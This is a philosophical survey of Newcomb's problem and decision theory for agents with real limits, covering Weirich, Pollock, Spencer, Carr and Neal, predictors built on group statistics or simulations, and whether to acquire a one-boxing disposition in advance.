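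According to Morton, Weirich would use burdens like these to explain satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A maximising argument can show that satisficing is the best way to decide. Morton suggests that it might even be rational, early in life, to make one maximising decision never to maximise again. That would be consistent with Weirich's principle, but the principle would then have little to do with how the person made later choices.

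Checking can be a bad idea even when it is free. Suppose the woman will follow whatever result she gets, and that she misreads her bills 30 percent of the time. On average, correct switches to B then save her 0.2 × 0.7 × $30, or $4.20, while mistaken switches cost her 0.8 × 0.3 × $20, or $4.80, so she is better off not checking. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent will respond to the information rationally. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* uses the same point to explain why a teacher who expects to give too much weight to a student's earlier marks might prefer not to know whose paper they are grading.

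Weirich also allows for mistakes in the beliefs and desires behind a decision. Morton reports that, for Weirich, agents who can easily correct their mistakes should maximise utility after correcting those that matter, while agents with limited powers need only make a reasonable effort to correct them first. Weirich can excuse a mistake that would take too much effort to find, though this raises separate questions about choices that follow from earlier errors. Morton objects that many people cannot tell which of their mistakes they could correct, or how much effort it would take. He suspects that Weirich would call such a person incurably irrational, and thinks the description fits most of us.

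Deliberation takes time and effort, so an agent facing the two boxes has reason to decide quickly. Further thought about the forecast cannot help someone who follows CDT, because nothing they found would change their choice. A follower of EDT might keep thinking in the hope of finding that, as Eells argued, their choice is no evidence about the forecast. But that discovery would gain them only an extra $1,000, from taking both boxes. If they think an afternoon of self-examination has a 10 percent chance of leading to it, the afternoon is worth at most $100 to them. It may be worth less, since being the sort of person who deliberates all afternoon may be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

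### Pollock's resource-bounded agent

In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock asks what people should do given their actual cognitive limits, not what ideal agents should do. He argues that real agents cannot store or compute all the preferences that standard theories attribute to them, and that subjective probabilities make no sense for such agents. He therefore uses beliefs about objective probabilities instead of subjective probabilities.

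Pollock's agents know very little about the world, so they have to draw conclusions they may later withdraw, which he calls defeasible reasoning. A woman who sees a wall that looks red concludes that it is red, and gives up the conclusion if she learns that a red light is shining on it. In an abstract in his annotated list of *Publications* (2013), Pollock argues that agents can reason about probabilities in the same way. They may assume that two things are statistically independent until they have information to the contrary, which saves them a great deal of work. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who had not heard about the predictor's record could reasonably assume that her choice of boxes is independent of what is in them.

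Defeasible reasoning also helps agents decide what to do. Pollock argues that agents should choose between plans rather than individual acts, because the value of an act depends on what else the agent is going to do. Suppose a man wants a tin of paint that is worth $8 more to him than its price, but driving into town would cost him $10. A trip just for the paint would lose him $2. If he is already going to the dentist in town, buying the paint adds only a $1 detour, so he gains $7. If the dentist then cancels, he has to reconsider buying the paint.

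Pollock calls the agent's whole collection of plans a master plan, and evaluates each new plan by what it adds. He thinks agents should find a good master plan and improve it when they can, rather than look for the best possible one. *Plans And Decisions* (2005) describes this as a process that never ends and has no precise target. There may be no best master plan, and real agents couldn't search for it anyway. Two plans may also differ in scope, such as a plan for the afternoon and a plan for the year, so it makes little sense to choose between them by comparing their expected values.

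Morton points out in a review of *Thinking about Acting* that an agent who accounts for all these limits may have more to think about than an ideal one. Considering which acts they can perform and which plans fit together could use up the reasoning capacity that the theory was supposed to save. Pollock argues at each stage that the calculations are manageable. Morton also notes that people make mistakes, and that a procedure that needs less memory may be harder to follow correctly. Pollock's theory may therefore be more useful for designing a limited agent that reliably follows its procedures than for advising people.

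### Valuing an act by trying it

People can also fail to do what they decide to do. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), Pollock describes someone choosing between going to a film and staying home with a book. The cinema can only be reached by bus, and there is a 50 percent chance of a bus strike. The standard calculation takes the value of the evening given that the person goes to the film, so it leaves out the risk of a strike. If the film is worth 10, the book 6 and a wasted trip to the bus stop 0, the standard calculation favours the film, even though trying to go is worth only 5, less than staying home.

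Pollock thinks the obvious remedy, treating "trying to go to the film" as the option, doesn't solve the problem, because a person may be unable even to try. He argues that no act is certain to succeed, including mental acts and simple movements such as wiggling a finger. He instead evaluates an act by its expected results if the agent can try to perform it. He shows that this is equivalent to applying the standard theory to conditional policies, which are policies of doing something if a certain condition holds.

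This gives a clear answer in the case of the nervous quirk. The agent has a pull towards taking either one box or both, which overrides 1 percent of the choices that go against it, and the predictor forecasts the act the pull favours. The agent thinks each direction of the pull is equally likely, and what the agent tries to do does not affect the pull. Under CDT, the million therefore adds $500,000 to the expected value of either attempt. An agent who tries to take one box has a 0.5 percent chance of taking both, which adds $5. An agent who tries to take both succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, which adds $995. Trying to two-box is therefore better by $990, so the slips reduce its usual $1,000 advantage by only $10.

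### Pollock's argument about Newcomb's problem

Pollock argued in 2010 that the usual arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing both include relevant considerations but are incomplete. He thought that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational choice.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box usually find the million. This supports one-boxing only with a further principle, such as EDT's rule of choice. Pollock had already rejected that rule in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), using Robert Stalnaker's version of the smoking case, in which a gene both causes cancer and makes people want to smoke. The rule advises against smoking, which Pollock thinks is clearly wrong, because refraining doesn't change a person's genes.

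The two-boxer's dominance argument also needs a further principle. The most obvious one, that an agent should always choose an option that does better in every state, is false because it implies that the student shouldn't study for her exam.

Pollock's remedy is to ask how the predictor makes the prediction. He holds that this produces a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT. His earlier definition of causal probability suggests how the steps of that argument could go.

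1. The predictor has a good record, so there must be some explanation of why forecasts match choices.
2. The predictor makes the forecast before the choice, using facts about the agent that already hold. These facts influence both the forecast and the choice.
3. An act cannot causally influence anything that comes before it. In working out what an act would bring about, the agent should therefore leave earlier facts with the probabilities they had before the act.
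4. Whether the opaque box is full is one of these earlier facts, so the million has the same causal probability whichever option the agent takes.
5. Two-boxing adds $1,000, and is therefore better.

Pollock's formula makes step 3 exact. If the Bs are the possible background states before an act A, the causal probability that A leads to an outcome O is

C-PROB(O) = Σ PROB(B) × PROB(O | A & B)

In the earlier example, the predictor fills the box for people with trait T, and the agent has an even chance of having it. People with T get the million whether they take one box or two, and people without T never get it, so the formula gives the million a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for either choice. EDT would use 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. Apart from its use of objective probabilities, Pollock's formula is very close to Lewis's theory, with the background states in place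 of dependency hypotheses.

Pollock's argument for two-boxing depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor secretly filled the box after seeing the choice, its record would be just as good, but the contents would no longer be part of the background. One-boxing would then cause the million to be there, and Pollock's rule would recommend it. The predictor's record alone therefore doesn't determine what to do, which supports Pollock's complaint that the argument for one-boxing is incomplete.

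A committed one-boxer will reject step 3. They can agree that the act doesn't influence the boxes' contents but deny that a rational agent must ignore what the act reveals about those contents. Pollock's main reason for thinking the agent must ignore it is the smoking gene case. That case is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the tickle defence lets EDT recommend smoking to anyone who notices the desire to smoke. Pollock explains well why two-boxing follows if only causal influence matters, but he gives one-boxers little new reason to accept that only causal influence matters.

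### Keeping to a plan

An agent who chooses a whole plan may reach a later step and no longer want to take it. Bermúdez discusses this problem in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (2010) and warns that making decision theory more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another. His paper appeared with Pollock's in *Realistic standards for decisions*, a journal issue that Weirich edited.

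Bermúdez uses the example of resolute choice, in which an agent carries out an earlier plan even though another act now looks better. Suppose a man plans to have one drink at a party and then go home, but after the drink he would rather stay. Going home may be the best plan for the evening as a whole, and people who keep such plans may do better than people who don't. But he has to decide while he prefers to stay. Bermúdez argues that resolute choice seems rational from a perspective that the agent doesn't have when he needs guidance. Making room for commitment may therefore make a theory more useful for assessing agents but less useful for guiding their choices.

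According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez argues that no account of utility, outcomes and choice over time lets decision theory guide, assess and predict choices all at once.

Morton raises a related difficulty for Weirich. Suppose a woman's best course is to choose A now and B later, but she will fail to choose B, with disastrous results. She won't correct this failure, even if she easily could. A rule that evaluates A by assuming she will correct every easily corrected mistake would lead her into the disaster. If she can foresee the failure, she should surely treat it as a fact about what will happen. This answer is harder to apply if a firm enough resolution now would change what she does later, because the prediction then depends partly on her present decision.

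### The best quantity that can guide the agent

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) offers a more general way to adapt decision theory to an agent's limits. He thinks the right rule can vary with the occasion. On each occasion, agents should maximise whichever quantity, such as actual value or expected utility, scores best among those that can guide them.

He begins with an example in which an agent must choose one of three closed boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the others holds $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing the box with the most money would be best, but the agent can't follow that rule without knowing where the $10 is. The agent can instead maximize expected utility by choosing the middle box, which is worth $9, compared with an expected $5 for either of the others.

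Spencer then applies the same structure to expected utility itself. A firefighter on the way to a burning building calculates the expected number of rescues for each of three doors and writes the results on a card. She then loses the card and has no time to recalculate. She remembers that the middle door's expected value was 9 and that the others were 0 and 10, but not which was which. The middle door is certain not to maximise expected utility, but she should plainly choose it. Spencer says that she should maximise her expectation of the doors' expected utilities, which is 9 for the middle door and 5 for each of the others.

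In Spencer's sense, a quantity can guide an agent only if the agent is in a position to know which option maximises it, and is still in that position on the supposition that they take that option. The firefighter is not in a position to know which option maximises ordinary expected utility. The man in Damascus fails the second requirement, because supposing that he goes to either city makes the other look better.

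In Newcomb's problem, causal expected utility meets both requirements. The agent can know that two-boxing maximises it, and supposing that they will two-box doesn't change this. Spencer also shows that causal expected utility scores at least as well as any rival that depends only on the agent's credences and utilities, so his theory requires two-boxing.

A one-boxer should object to Spencer's scoring method, because EDT's quantity could also guide the agent and loses only on its score. Spencer scores a quantity by how much value the agent expects from maximising it, using the agent's present credences without conditioning on the act. If the agent's credence that the box is full is one half, causal expected utility scores $501,000 and EDT's quantity scores $500,000. EDT's quantity would score higher if the credences were conditional on the act. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible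 scoring method that favours EDT's quantity without sometimes ranking it above actual value, which would be absurd. This challenges evidential theorists to find one, but they may doubt that a rule for choosing needs such a score.

### Which limits to hold fixed

All these proposals excuse agents for some limits and not for others. Carr argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that there is no privileged way to decide which limits to excuse. Her subject is what people ought to believe, but she says some of her points extend to practical rationality.

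Carr starts from the way "ought" works in ordinary language, where it depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on the circumstances the speaker holds fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second holds her distance from the library fixed. Holding more circumstances fixed usually lowers the standard an agent has to meet.

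Theorists of limited rationality normally treat limits such as slow reasoning and poor memory as fixed, but they still criticise people for bias and wishful thinking. Carr asks what justifies this distinction. Bias can be as universal as forgetting, and people can improve their memory and logic with practice, just as they can reduce their biases. She concludes that the distinction depends on convention, context or both, and that only ideal standards avoid this dependence.

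The phone contract shows how the objection applies to Weirich. If the woman's shortage of time is fixed, choosing A without checking is rational. If she is short of time only because she wastes her mornings, one could say that she ought to have checked. Weirich's distinction between mistakes that agents can and cannot reasonably correct doesn't settle this by itself, because the dispute is about what she can reasonably correct.

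One reply is to count the cost of overcoming a limit. If the woman could remove her uncertainty with an hour's work, at a cost of $20, the calculation can include that cost instead of treating her uncertainty as either fixed or freely correctable. This reply works less well for faults like bias, which people may be able to overcome but seldom will.

Carr's own discussion suggests another reply. She argues in part that standards for belief make no allowance for particular people's abilities, although a principled standard would. She accepts that practical standards do make this allowance. For example, Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give away $123 billion, but people who don't have the money can't have that duty. Decision theorists can therefore hold fixed what a particular agent is unable to change now. This reduces the role of convention but doesn't eliminate it, because "unable" can be read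 more or less strictly.

One can also accept the objection and state which limits a verdict assumes. Carr doesn't regard dependence on context as a reason to abandon nonideal theories, and two verdicts that hold different limits fixed need not conflict. The objection then matters most where changing the limits changes the recommendation, as it does in Newcomb's problem under EDT. According to EDT, an agent who is 99 percent sure of having trait T should one-box if their imperfect self-knowledge is held fixed. If it is a fault they ought to correct first, and correcting it would make them certain, they should two-box. A defender of Eells needs a reason to prefer the second description. CDT recommends two-boxing under both.

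### Whether limited reasoning changes the answer

Slow or careless reasoning does not by itself make one-boxing better under either CDT or EDT. The CDT argument for two-boxing only requires comparing $1,000 with nothing, without estimating the forecast. Weirich would excuse an agent who couldn't find the better option, but this excuse would apply to few people who understand the problem. Under EDT, limited reasoning matters when it leaves agents ignorant of something about themselves that the predictor has detected, and bad arithmetic alone doesn't necessarily do that.

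Spencer's firefighter suggests an exception. Suppose a tired agent remembers working out that two-boxing had the higher causal expected utility, by $1,000, but thinks she may instead have found that one-boxing was ahead by $799,000. If she can't check, and her credence in the second possibility is above one in 800, then one-boxing has the higher expectation of causal expected utility, and by Spencer's approach to the fire she should take one box. Even a slight doubt matters because the possible advantage of one-boxing is so much larger than that of two-boxing.

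Unlike the firefighter, who had no time to recalculate, the tired agent needs only to recall that the contents of the boxes are already fixed and that the two together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. If she can follow that reasoning, she can know which option CDT recommends, and her doubt about her memory no longer matters. If she understands it but still suspects that her choice affects the contents, her doubt is about how the predictor works.

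## What a predictor could know about an ordinary person

Most of the examples so far give the predictor a test for some trait T without explaining how anyone could carry it out. A real predictor would need information about the person, such as their beliefs, plans or character, or ordinary facts that correlate with one choice more than the other. Whether the person's choice is still evidence about the prediction depends partly on how much of this information they have too.

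### Beliefs, dispositions and intentions

*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) compares three examples philosophers have given of people who are "transparent" to others. Derek Parfit imagines a driver stranded in the desert who offers a stranger a reward for taking him home. The driver always gives himself away when he lies, so the stranger can tell whether he believes he will pay. In an example that David Gauthier adapts from David Hume, a farmer needs a neighbour's help with the harvest a week before the neighbour needs his, and each can see the other's dispositions. In John Broome's example, a wolf can tell what a shepherd intends, and will let the flock pass if the shepherd is going to hand over a lamb afterwards. All three men would gain a great deal if others expected them to make a small sacrifice later, but when the time came, they would gain nothing by making it.

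Greene argues that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter here only as evidence of what someone will do. A stranger who sees that the driver sincerely believes he will pay should still leave him stranded if she expects him to change his mind at home. Greene therefore defines transparency as being reliably predictable. For example, the driver might have a 90 percent chance of rescue if he would pay and 10 percent if he would not.

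In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays $1 million to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not they actually drink it. Greene doubts that anyone would want to reward an intention for its own sake, or could detect one as reliably as the puzzle requires.

Greene thinks situations like the driver's are common. Decisions about parole, tenure and security clearance seem to involve forecasts of someone's behaviour. A runner can even be in this position alone. She tries to get herself out of the house by promising herself to run three laps instead of her usual four, but if she predicts that she will run the fourth anyway, she stays at home.

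Greene calls these "open" Newcomb problems, because the person already knows the forecast when choosing. EDT and CDT agree about them. Under either theory, the driver should keep his money once he is home. The theories conflict only in "closed" problems, where the person doesn't know the forecast, and Greene concedes that these may be very rare.

### Doubts about real cases

Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that no real person ever has faced or will face Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor who is only 90 percent accurate. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally take the puzzle to have. In *Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?*, a chapter in Ahmed's edited collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), Bermúdez argues that an ideal agent could never face the problem, and that none of the real-life examples philosophers have proposed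 is genuine. He challenges his opponents to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could have the conditional probabilities it requires.

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) raise a different doubt. They think the puzzle mixes two incompatible games. In one, the predictor fixes how probable each forecast is given each choice. In the other, the agent freely sets the probability of each choice, independently of the forecast. If the predictor has any skill, both conditions can hold only for an agent who is certain to make one particular choice. But two-boxers don't need the second game, because they claim only that the choice doesn't influence the forecast. Neal points out that the choice and the forecast can still be correlated without that influence.

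### Neal's conditions

Neal's paper is an attempt to meet Bermúdez's challenge. He lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. For example, the predictor must be part of the physical world and unable to see the future, and the participants must include some careful thinkers as well as people who make each choice. The most demanding condition concerns what participants know about themselves. Let C be the proposition that the forecast is correct, and B everything the participant knows that could bear on it. Then

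Cr(C | one-box & B) = Cr(C | two-box & B) = R

B may include a headache, a memory of hating a decision theory course, or a feeling of leaning towards one box. None of this should change how much the participant trusts the forecast, conditional on their choice. For a real case, Neal asks only that these credences be close to R.

He uses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger to show how easily a case can fail this condition. A philosophy student is a contestant on a show whose forecaster is right 99 percent of the time. The forecaster asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer, before choosing, that the opaque box is empty. The 99 percent is accurate for contestants in general, but she can't apply it to herself. If she were new to philosophy and had no idea what other students chose, she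 could learn something about them from her own choice, and so about the forecast.

### Forecasts from ordinary facts

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and learns how often people in each category one-box. The categories might combine place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course. These facts don't have to influence the choice. Height could help the predictor because it correlates with sex, if men and women tend to choose differently.

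In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to group A, where 5 percent one-box, and the rest belong to group B, where 55 percent do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's group, it correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. It can be equally accurate about both by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 13.9 percent of A. It then correctly predicts 77 percent of each, far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing. Greene cites Lewis's point that the threshold rises to about two thirds if utility grows with the logarithm of money, but 77 percent would still be enough.

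The predictor can't collect its data just by asking people what they would do, since they might act differently with real money in front of them. Neal suggests deceiving test subjects into thinking they face a predictor of some stated accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for it. If their choices can't be predicted that accurately, the predictor tries again with new subjects and a lower figure. Once it can achieve the accuracy it states, it no longer has to lie. This would be expensive and unethical, but it requires no new technology.

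An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 gives some idea of how well a person's earlier choices might predict what they do in Newcomb's problem. Forty people first played a series of Prisoner's Dilemma games. The experimenters then told them that a computer program had used their answers to predict whether they would take one box or two, and 65 percent took one. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake. But the experimenters later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using data from the same forty people.

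### What participants should believe

Suppose a woman knows that she is in group A and that the predictor fills the box for 13.9 percent of that group's members. Her credence that the box contains the million is then 13.9 percent whatever she chooses, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

Now suppose she knows the same statistics but not her own group, perhaps because it depends on a gene. If she one-boxes, her credence that she is in B rises from 20 to 73 percent. Her credence that the box contains the million is 77 percent if she one-boxes and 23 percent if she two-boxes. Her case still meets Neal's condition, even though she knows exactly how the predictor works.

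She might instead know her group but have no idea how its members choose. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about them. Neal calculates how confident she should be in the forecast when the predictor is 70 percent accurate and there are two groups. If the groups are the same size, she should be exactly 70 percent confident. If one group contains 80 percent of people, she should be about 72 percent confident if she belongs to that group and 63 percent if she belongs to the other.

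Private knowledge can lower her trust further. Suppose one participant in five gets a headache while deliberating, and the predictor doesn't know who. In one of Neal's models with equal groups, someone with a headache should be only 56 percent confident that the forecast is right, because the predictor could be accurate overall without being much good at predicting people with headaches.

Neal treats large departures from R as failures of his condition, but they don't always end the conflict between EDT and CDT. In his most lopsided example, a participant with strong opinions about how each group chooses should be 77 percent confident in the forecast after one-boxing and only 29 percent confident after two-boxing. EDT still values one-boxing about $55,000 more than two-boxing.

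Someone who thinks of a clever new argument for two-boxing may suspect that no statistics apply to them. Suppose the forecast is 70 percent accurate for typical people and no better than chance for exceptional ones, and a person's choice is no evidence of which kind they are. EDT then recommends one-boxing to anyone who thinks the chance that they are typical is greater than 1 in 400. Few people could be that sure they are exceptional, so Neal seems to have met Bermúdez's challenge.

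Neal's answer depends on people being less than perfectly rational. If all participants were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice and there would be nothing to predict. Eells thought that a common cause could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumes nobody is mistaken about decision theory, when people plainly are, and stay mistaken for decades.

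### Why Neal takes both boxes

To bring out what he thinks is wrong with one-boxing here, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It fills every participant's box if most people in the population one-box, and nobody's if most two-box. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is, say, either 80 or 20 percent. A man who thinks these equally likely, and considers himself typical, should be 80 percent confident of the million if he one-boxes, because

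(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

Groups A and B show the same pattern. The table gives people's average winnings.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
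| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each group, but one-boxers do better overall, only because most of them are in group B. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The reversal supports Neal's view that one-boxers do better because of their group and not because of their choice, though a one-boxer who doesn't know their own group can still insist that the bottom row is what matters.

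Real causes would be much harder to trace. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps skill at bowling, any of which might be connected with how they choose. He argues that a participant who knew all the causal details would take both boxes, whatever the details were, and should therefore do the same without knowing them. Ahmed rejects this step because people's choice is a sign of what is in the opaque box only until they learn the details. He sees nothing wrong with taking one box before learning them and both boxes afterwards.

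Neal answers with a version of the smoking case in which a lesion causes cancer and also affects which decision rule people use. He thinks people following EDT would pay to find out whether they have the lesion and then smoke either way, which seems irrational to him. The figures for A and B suggest instead that participants following EDT would refuse to learn their group, even for free. Those who learned it would take both boxes, and before learning it they would expect about $312,000 on average, compared with $770,000 from one-boxing without knowing their group. This result is still awkward for EDT, but committed one-boxers already accept it when they refuse to look inside the box.

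Voting is a more familiar case that Neal considers close to the impersonal problem. A conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate but knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She takes her decision about whether to vote as a sign of what other conscientious people will do. If she cares only about the result, she should stay at home under EDT, because her voting would be a sign that her opponents are voting too. Under CDT, it may also be best to stay at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to change the result.

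### Predicting almost perfectly

Neal doubts that categories could ever give an accuracy like 99.99 percent. Someone's choice may depend on whether they recall a certain memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in detail and simulate both their thoughts and the room they are in. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If that view is right, a simulation this detailed would be conscious, and participants who knew about it could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulated one.

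If they are real, taking both boxes gains them $1,000. If they are simulated, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the real participant $1 million. With even odds of being either, one-boxing is better under CDT by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends one-boxing, so the theories no longer disagree.

This assumes that a simulated participant would care what the real one gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since the two are nearly identical and neither knows which one they are. CDT favours one-boxing if a participant's credence in being simulated is above one in 1,001, so even someone who gives functionalism a 1 percent chance should one-box if they would otherwise accept the argument.

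Quantum physics rules out simulating an exact copy of a person. Neal suspects that simulating a conscious near-copy is possible in principle, but that for some people the near-copy would often choose differently from the original. A predictor could easily copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary computer, but Neal regards that as a separate problem.

A similar uncertainty could arise without a computer. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, suggests giving someone the same choice on two successive days. If they could be made to forget the first day, the experimenter could use that day's choice to fill the boxes for the second. According to the post, the person would only need to be fairly confident that this had happened. Someone who couldn't tell which day it was would be in much the same position as Neal's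 participant, since their choice might determine what they find tomorrow. According to CDT, someone who knew it was the second day should take both boxes.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable could run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three, in which the real participant and all the simulated ones choose at random, each taking one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulated participants one-box is

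q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means two-boxing about one time in 6,000. The gain over always one-boxing is eight cents.

The amount is trivial, but CDT does not recommend one-boxing for certain here. If all the others are sure to one-box, no single simulated choice matters, because the other two already form a majority. The participant's only reason to prefer either option is then the one chance in four that they are real and could pick up an extra $1,000. In general, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

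¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

where 2p(1 − p) is the probability that the other two simulated participants disagree. The difference is zero when p is 0.99983, so a participant who expects the others to randomise in this way has no reason to do anything else.

Neal concentrates on that solution, but the difference is also zero when p is about one in 6,000. For smaller p, two-boxing is better. Participants who are practically certain that their counterparts will two-box should therefore two-box too, and the real participant will get only $1,000. CDT leads to the better result only if participants start out slightly less certain.

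All this requires that participants be free to randomise. Neal considers Nozick's penalty for doing so as arbitrary as a penalty for using logarithms.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Neal's participant can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, because the participant may be the simulation that determines what goes into them. Neal accepts that one could therefore refuse to call this situation a Newcomb problem. He says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible, which is close to what Mackie thought.

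This seems the better description, since CDT recommends one-boxing here for the same reason it does for anyone with enough doubt about whether the contents are fixed. Neal's argument still weakens one common reason for one-boxing, because people who feel sure they should take one box from a nearly infallible predictor may be responding to a situation in which CDT would agree with them. But the calculation in favour of one-boxing also works with a much less accurate predictor, so evidential theorists can keep their argument without assuming a nearly infallible one.

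They might also question whether high accuracy requires a simulation. A predictor who invited only philosophers with published views on the problem could predict their choices very accurately by reading their papers. But a philosopher who has defended two-boxing for thirty years also knows what is in those papers and, like the student on the show, can infer that the box is empty without using the predictor's record.

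The predictor's method also matters for functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Under FDT, agents choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone computes or simulates it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one-boxing because they assume the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. A predictor who uses categories has no such model, so Neal thinks FDT may recommend two-boxing in that case. If the model is accurate enough to be conscious, CDT recommends one-boxing as well. FDT might then differ from CDT only for simulations accurate enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing but not accurate enough to be conscious.

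## Whether to form a one-boxing disposition in advance

Someone who hears about the predictor's test early enough can still change some of the facts the forecast will be based on, for instance by acquiring a disposition to one-box. CDT recommends acquiring this disposition if the forecast has not yet been made, even though it recommends taking both boxes once their contents are fixed.

### What the disposition is worth

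Suppose a woman learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Friday, and that on Saturday she will choose whether to take one box or both. She is currently disposed to take both. She can pay $10,000 for training that will leave her disposed to take one, though she will follow the new disposition only 95 percent of the time. The predictor identifies people's dispositions correctly 90 percent of the time but can't foresee when they will act against them.

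On Monday, what the predictor will find still depends causally on what she does. The opaque box has a 90 percent chance of being full if she trains and a 10 percent chance if she doesn't. Under CDT, her options are worth

Training: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 − $10,000 = $890,050

No training: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

EDT gives the same values, as long as her decision to train gives her no other evidence about the forecast. Under either theory, she should be willing to pay up to $799,050 for the training.

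The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If its accuracy is r, training is better when

r × $1,000,000 + $50 − $10,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which means that r must exceed 1,010,950 / 2,000,000, or about 0.505. If the training were free and she always followed it, the threshold would be 0.5005, which is also the accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing. A causal theorist on Monday therefore wants the disposition in almost exactly the cases where an evidential theorist on Saturday wants the act.

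The agent's lapses earn her the extra $50 in the first calculation, because the predictor doesn't foresee them. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post, describes a two-boxer called Rachel who envies one-boxers their disposition but not their choice. Rachel would most like to have the disposition when the predictor examines her, and then take both boxes. If the predictor can foresee the act itself with an accuracy of 0.9, lapses cost the agent money. The chance of a full box falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, and training is worth $850,050. Even then, the training would pay for itself if the agent followed it just 2 percent of the time.

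### Too late and too early

By Saturday morning the training is not worth buying. It costs $10,000, and 95 percent of the time it makes her leave $1,000 behind, so on average she is $10,950 worse off whether the box is full or empty. Monday's argument relied on the disposition influencing the forecast, which is no longer possible.

Pruss (2010) distinguishes two easily confused claims about Tamara, who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The first is that she would have got far more if she had been disposed to one-box. The second is that she would have got $1,000 less if she had merely taken one box on this occasion, because the predictor would have made the same forecast. The first claim gives people who still have time a reason to train themselves to one-box, but it gives Tamara no reason to leave the $1,000.

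Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born, which leaves the agent no time to form a one-boxing disposition first. Nothing the agent does can affect the forecast, so under CDT even an agent who can irrevocably bind themselves to a future course of action will take both boxes. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend standard decision theory on the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it. Meacham rejects this principle, and he points out that it wouldn't excuse CDT's poor winnings in Newcomb's problem anyway, since agents who can bind themselves also do poorly in this case.

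Under EDT, binding oneself to take one box can be worthwhile even after the forecast, when it is pointless under CDT. Suppose both boxes are transparent. An agent who follows EDT will take both once she sees what they hold, because her choice then gives her no evidence about the contents. But before she looks, binding herself to take one box is good evidence that the million is there, even if the predictor acted years ago, so she should bind herself at any time before she looks.

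People may not know whether the forecast has happened. If q is the woman's credence that it is still to come, CDT favours training when

q × $789,050 > (1 − q) × $10,950

or when q is above about 1.4 percent. A person who thinks there is one chance in fifty that the predictor has yet to examine them should therefore pay for the training.

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the test only after the boxes are filled. Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that one could still acquire a one-boxing disposition years earlier, in case the problem arises. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, responds with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor puts $1 million in the box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people with a one-boxing disposition usually get $1,000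 and the others usually get $1,001,000. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, people with the disposition lose about as much in this case as they gain in the ordinary one. Paying $10,000 for the disposition therefore makes sense only if the chance of facing the ordinary problem exceeds the chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge by at least about 1.25 percentage points.

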